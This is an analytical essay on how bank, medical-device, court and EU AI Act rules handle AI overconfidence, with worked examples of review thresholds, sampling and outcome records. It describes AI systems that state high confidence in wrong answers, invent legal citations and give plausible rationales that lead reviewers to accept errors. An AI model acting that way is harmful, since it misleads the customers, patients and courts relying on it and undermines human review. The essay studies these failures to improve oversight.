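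Examiners can sort each use of AI into one of four risk tiers. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors that determine the tier: the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, the effect on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of its data, how well its outputs can be explained, and where the system came from. The factors do not include how accurate the system's stated confidence is. Real-time credit decisions fall in the highest tier and AI-assisted underwriting in the next, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026).

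The OCC also suggests that banks define a system's limits in terms they can test, including when it should abstain or pass a case to a person. A limit based on confidence protects customers only if the system's confidence figures are accurate. Suppose a bank requires a person to review every answer below 90% confidence. In the earlier example of 300 graded answers, staff would review the 60 that averaged 88%. The other 240, which averaged 97%, would go through without review. The bank could truthfully report that the limit had worked as designed, even though 36 of those 240 answers were wrong.

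State bank supervisors have their own framework, which *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes as a set of questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, so their framework may affect more institutions than the OCC's.

Examiners' questions so far have mostly concerned control of AI systems. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that in October examiners were asking whether people remain involved in key decisions, whether banks can trace an AI agent's decisions, and how banks would shut an agent down. It also reports that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans, out of fear that AI could disrupt financial markets. A bank could satisfy supervisors on all of these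 serious risks while its chatbot gave wrong answers with 97% confidence.

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, has a broader model risk policy than the US agencies do. Its principles, in force since May 2024, call for independent validation and performance monitoring, and they do not exclude generative AI. They apply mainly to banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Both the British and the American guidance apply to banks, so neither helps a saver who asks a general chatbot where to put a pension.

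### A doctor who can review the basis

In the US, the rules for a medical AI system depend heavily on whether a doctor can check its reasoning. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- it does not analyze medical images or signals, such as heart tracings;
- it displays or analyzes medical information;
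- it gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient;
- the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. It recommends that developers meet the last condition by describing in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in clinical validation. A doctor could therefore learn the software's error rate from a validation study, but the exemption doesn't depend on calibration.

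Independent review is easiest when the basis for a recommendation is outside the software. If a program recommends a drug because a guideline names it for patients with a certain test result, the doctor can check both the guideline and the result. A language model can give a reason for any answer, including a wrong one, and that reason may not be what produced the answer. In the chest imaging study from Seoul, better rationales raised the odds that readers would accept a wrong suggestion. A rationale can therefore appear to satisfy the legal condition while making the error harder to catch.

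Under the revision, the FDA also no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. That is reasonable for a well-established treatment. But models often give one diagnosis when several are plausible, so the developer needs good evidence that only one option is appropriate.

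Software that analyzes images cannot use the exemption, though a language model that analyzes a radiologist's written description of a scan might qualify. Software meant for patients cannot use the exemption either. A general chatbot may still avoid device regulation, because the FDA's authority depends largely on the purpose its maker intends. A company that markets a chatbot for general information rather than diagnosis may not have to show the FDA how accurate its medical answers are.

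The clearest request for calibration in medicine comes from a reporting standard, not a law. TRIPOD+AI, which an international group of researchers published in 2024, is a checklist for studies of clinical prediction models. Researchers who follow it report how they measured performance, including calibration and discrimination. Journals can require it, and hospitals can prefer products whose studies follow it. However, it covers only what researchers publish, and it was designed for models that predict a diagnosis or outcome, not for chatbots that answer open questions.

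### Lawyers who must verify

Courts have acted more directly by making whoever files a document responsible for its citations. Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure has long required lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before they sign a filing. In late May 2026, the Florida Supreme Court added a more specific duty to the state's rules. According to UNC Law Library, filers there must verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited".

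This duty works well for invented cases. A search for a case gives the same result whether the AI system expressed 60% or 99% confidence, so a lawyer who searches for every citation does not need the confidence figure. The duty is harder to apply when the case is real but the filing misstates its holding. Courts may read "accurately cited" to cover that error, but a lawyer could also read it as a duty to get the names, numbers and quotations right, which takes far less work than reading each judgment.

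The American Bar Association, the largest US lawyers' organization, issued Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024 on how its model ethics rules apply to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, because each state sets the rules that bind its lawyers. Under the opinion, lawyers must understand a tool's limits, check its output as closely as the tool and task require, and be candid with the court. Managers must also supervise how others in the firm use AI.

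Opinion 512 also accepts sampling in some cases. A lawyer who uses AI to summarize many long contracts need not read them all if the lawyer has tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate. This test is close to the graded sample an institution can use to measure overconfidence, but the opinion gives no sample size. If a lawyer checks 20 of 500 summaries at random and finds no errors, almost 70 of the 500 could still be wrong at the usual 95% confidence level. That many errors might be acceptable for a first look at a company's contracts, but not for a list of every contract with a particular penalty clause.

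Court rules apply only to court filings. A lawyer who uses AI for a private memo or a contract still owes the client a duty of competence, but no judge will routinely ask whether anyone verified the AI's output.

### The EU's requirements for accuracy

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems and on organizations that use them. Three of its articles are most relevant to overconfidence.

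Article 13 requires providers to supply instructions that describe the system's accuracy, how they measured it and the circumstances that could reduce it. Article 14 requires them to design the system so that people can oversee it, interpret its output and overrule it. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life, but none of the three articles mentions calibration.

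Disclosed accuracy could still make overconfidence much easier to find. Suppose a provider declares that its system is right 85% of the time, and a hospital finds that the system's stated confidence averages 97% on 500 ordinary cases. The hospital can infer overconfidence of about 12 percentage points without grading any answers. The inference fails if the hospital's cases are harder or easier than the provider's test cases, or if the provider's figure treats abstentions differently. But the comparison takes almost no work and gives the hospital a good reason to run a proper test.

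Article 14 also requires providers to enable the people who oversee a system to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A general warning may not help much. In the photograph experiment, people who knew the AI was overconfident accepted less of its wrong advice but also less of its right advice. Giving overseers a measured error rate for each confidence level would be more useful.

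The Act covers only some uses in the three sectors. In finance, the high-risk list includes systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals and systems that price their life or health insurance. It doesn't include investment advice or loans to companies. In law, the list includes systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law, but not the tools lawyers use to draft briefs. In medicine, it includes systems that prioritize emergency patients. AI in a medical device also counts as high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment before sale.

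These duties were postponed in 2026 and will take effect on December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

| Rule | Who must act | Measured calibration | Disclosed error rates | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US model risk guidance, 2026 | Banks, though not for generative or agentic AI | Comparison with outcomes; not binding | No | Critical review by independent experts; not binding |
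| OCC framework, 2026 | Bank examiners | No duty | No duty | Examiners may ask whether it is effective |
| US exemption for clinical decision support | Software developers | No | FDA recommends validation results | A professional must be able to review the basis |
| TRIPOD+AI | Researchers | Yes, for prediction models | Yes | No |
| Florida court rule, 2026 | Anyone who files a document | No | No | Verification of every authority |
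| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | Lawyers; advisory | No | No | Depends on the tool and the task |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 to 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | No | Yes | Systems must allow effective oversight |

### Is human review enough?

The best argument for human review is that a person who verifies every answer doesn't need to know how confident the system was. Overconfidence causes harm by leading people to skip checks, so a duty to check everything would remove that harm. The duty is also simple to state and applies to any model, even after an update.

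Liability gives people a reason to carry out that duty. Courts hold lawyers responsible for AI errors in their filings, and the OCC considers a bank responsible for complying with the law even when a chatbot misstates a fee. A bank that expects to compensate customers has a reason to catch such errors early.

The argument is convincing where an independent source can settle the question and the reviewer has time to consult it, as with a citation, a tax rule or a figure in a company filing. It is much weaker for a diagnosis or a judgment about a borrower, where the reviewer has to decide whether the system's answer seems right. Most volunteers who received no outcome feedback failed to notice overconfidence, and they still would not have known which answers were wrong if they had been responsible for the decision.

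The OCC recognizes part of this problem. According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), a reviewer may need the expertise, information, capacity and authority to reject or stop an action, and large numbers of approvals can make oversight ineffective. The National Law Review notes that an approval process that amounts to clicking a button may not provide meaningful oversight.

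Suppose a loan officer receives 120 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day, or one every four minutes. A proper check takes 15 minutes, so the officer can check 32 and has to approve the other 88 unread. The bank's records will still show that a person approved those 88. If 10% of the recommendations are wrong, the officer will catch about three of the 12 errors by checking at random.

An officer who must review every AI recommendation under time pressure has to choose which ones to review carefully. The officer would do better to start with the most doubtful, but that requires stated confidence figures that distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

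Reviewers with enough expertise and time can still lack feedback. Suppose a bank's system makes 1,000 recommendations, 150 of them wrong, and reviewers overrule 60. A later investigation finds that 45 of these overrides were right and 15 were wrong. The bank may conclude that its reviewers are good at finding errors, since three quarters of their changes were improvements. But they missed 105 errors among the 940 recommendations they accepted, which the bank would discover only by checking those recommendations. Override analysis, which SR 11-7 discussed in detail, covers only the 60 overrides. Showing reviewers a random sample of cases they accepted, with the right answers, would give them the feedback that let volunteers learn.

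Liability is also limited because it encourages checking only if errors come to light, and many errors in diagnoses, contracts and refused loans never do. It falls mainly on the institution that uses the system, although the vendor knows more about its performance. The American Banker article reports that vendors' contracts typically limit their liability to 12 months of fees, and that since January 2026 insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. If a bank pays $100,000 a year for a system that causes $2 million in losses, a vendor with such a contract would bear at most 5% of them. That vendor has little financial reason to correct overconfidence unless its customers can measure it.

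### The cost of checking everything

Checking every answer can use up most of the time an AI system saves. Suppose a system drafts discharge summaries for a hospital and saves a doctor 12 minutes on each one. If a careful check takes 10 minutes, the hospital gains 2 minutes per summary. If the check takes 15 minutes, the hospital loses 3 minutes per summary by using the system.

This creates pressure to skim. A hospital that bought the system to save 12 minutes will have planned its staffing around that saving, so doctors may not have 10 minutes for each check. Even under a strict duty to check, they may then sign without checking, and supervisors will struggle to detect this from the paperwork.

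Testing a sample takes much less time than checking every summary. If the hospital produces 10,000 summaries a year, checking them all takes about 1,670 hours, roughly one full-time job. Having two experts grade a sample of 300, as in the earlier test, takes 100 hours, or 6% as much. The test shows whether the hospital can safely check fewer summaries, and which ones to check. It doesn't replace the checks, because it finds only the errors in the sample.

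A sensible rule would therefore depend on how much harm an error could do and whether there is an independent source to check against. Full verification is reasonable for decisions that could kill a patient and for citations in a court filing, where checking that a case exists takes about a minute and an invented one can mislead a judge. For large numbers of lower-stakes decisions, such as sorting customer complaints, requiring users to grade a random sample and set a review threshold from the results would probably prevent more harm per hour of work than full verification would. Opinion 512 already allows something similar for contract summaries.

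### Incident reports and outcome records

A regulator could require institutions to report serious errors, as several already do. Makers of medical devices in the US must tell the FDA when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, but this rule does not cover software outside the definition of a device. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of fundamental rights.

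Incident reports can reveal a dangerous fault quickly, and one report may be enough to warn every hospital that uses the same system. But these reports, like the count of court cases involving AI errors, cannot show how often a system is wrong, because they leave out its right answers and the errors nobody noticed.

The legal research services Lexis and Westlaw already keep something like an incident record by adding warnings to court decisions that discuss citations that AI is suspected of inventing. By June 5, 2026, Lexis had marked 889 decisions and Westlaw 797, according to UNC Law Library. Records of errors need careful labeling. When Judge Castel attached one of the invented opinions to his decision in Mata v. Avianca, both services at first loaded its full text and linked the citations in it, some of which led to other invented cases. They removed the text within days.

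Measuring calibration requires records of outcomes, both right answers and errors. A useful record would contain the system's answer, its stated confidence, the model version, whether a person checked the answer, how the institution chose it for checking and whether it proved right. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* describes records that would let a bank reconstruct significant AI actions, and the EU's AI Act requires users of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. Such logs help investigators explain a known error, but they can't be used to measure calibration unless they also show whether each answer proved right. If a missed tumor takes two years to appear, a hospital that keeps its logs for only six months will have deleted the confidence figure by then.

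Sharing outcome records would make them far more useful. A hospital that grades two random answers a week needs 85 weeks to collect the 169 answers required to distinguish 95% accuracy from 90%, and the provider will probably have changed the model by then. If 50 hospitals with the same system each graded two answers a week and pooled their results, they would have enough in two weeks. Each hospital would need about 40 minutes of expert time a week. The pooled records would also contain more cases of rare diseases, where overconfidence is most likely to go unnoticed.

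Mandatory records would contain sensitive information about patients, clients or borrowers. Institutions may worry that a record of errors will help people sue them, which gives them a reason to grade the AI's answers generously. Results combined across institutions can mislead a hospital whose patients differ from those elsewhere or whose staff word their requests to the AI differently. Regulators could reduce these problems by collecting only graded results without names, choosing the sample themselves and protecting the records from use in lawsuits, as some countries do for reports of medical errors. Injured patients would still need to be free to prove their claims with other evidence.

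A voluntary system would probably attract only the institutions that already test carefully. There is therefore a good case for making outcome records compulsory where errors are serious and rarely discovered, as with diagnoses and refused loans. The case is weaker for court filings, because opponents and judges already check many citations and can find invented cases by looking them up.
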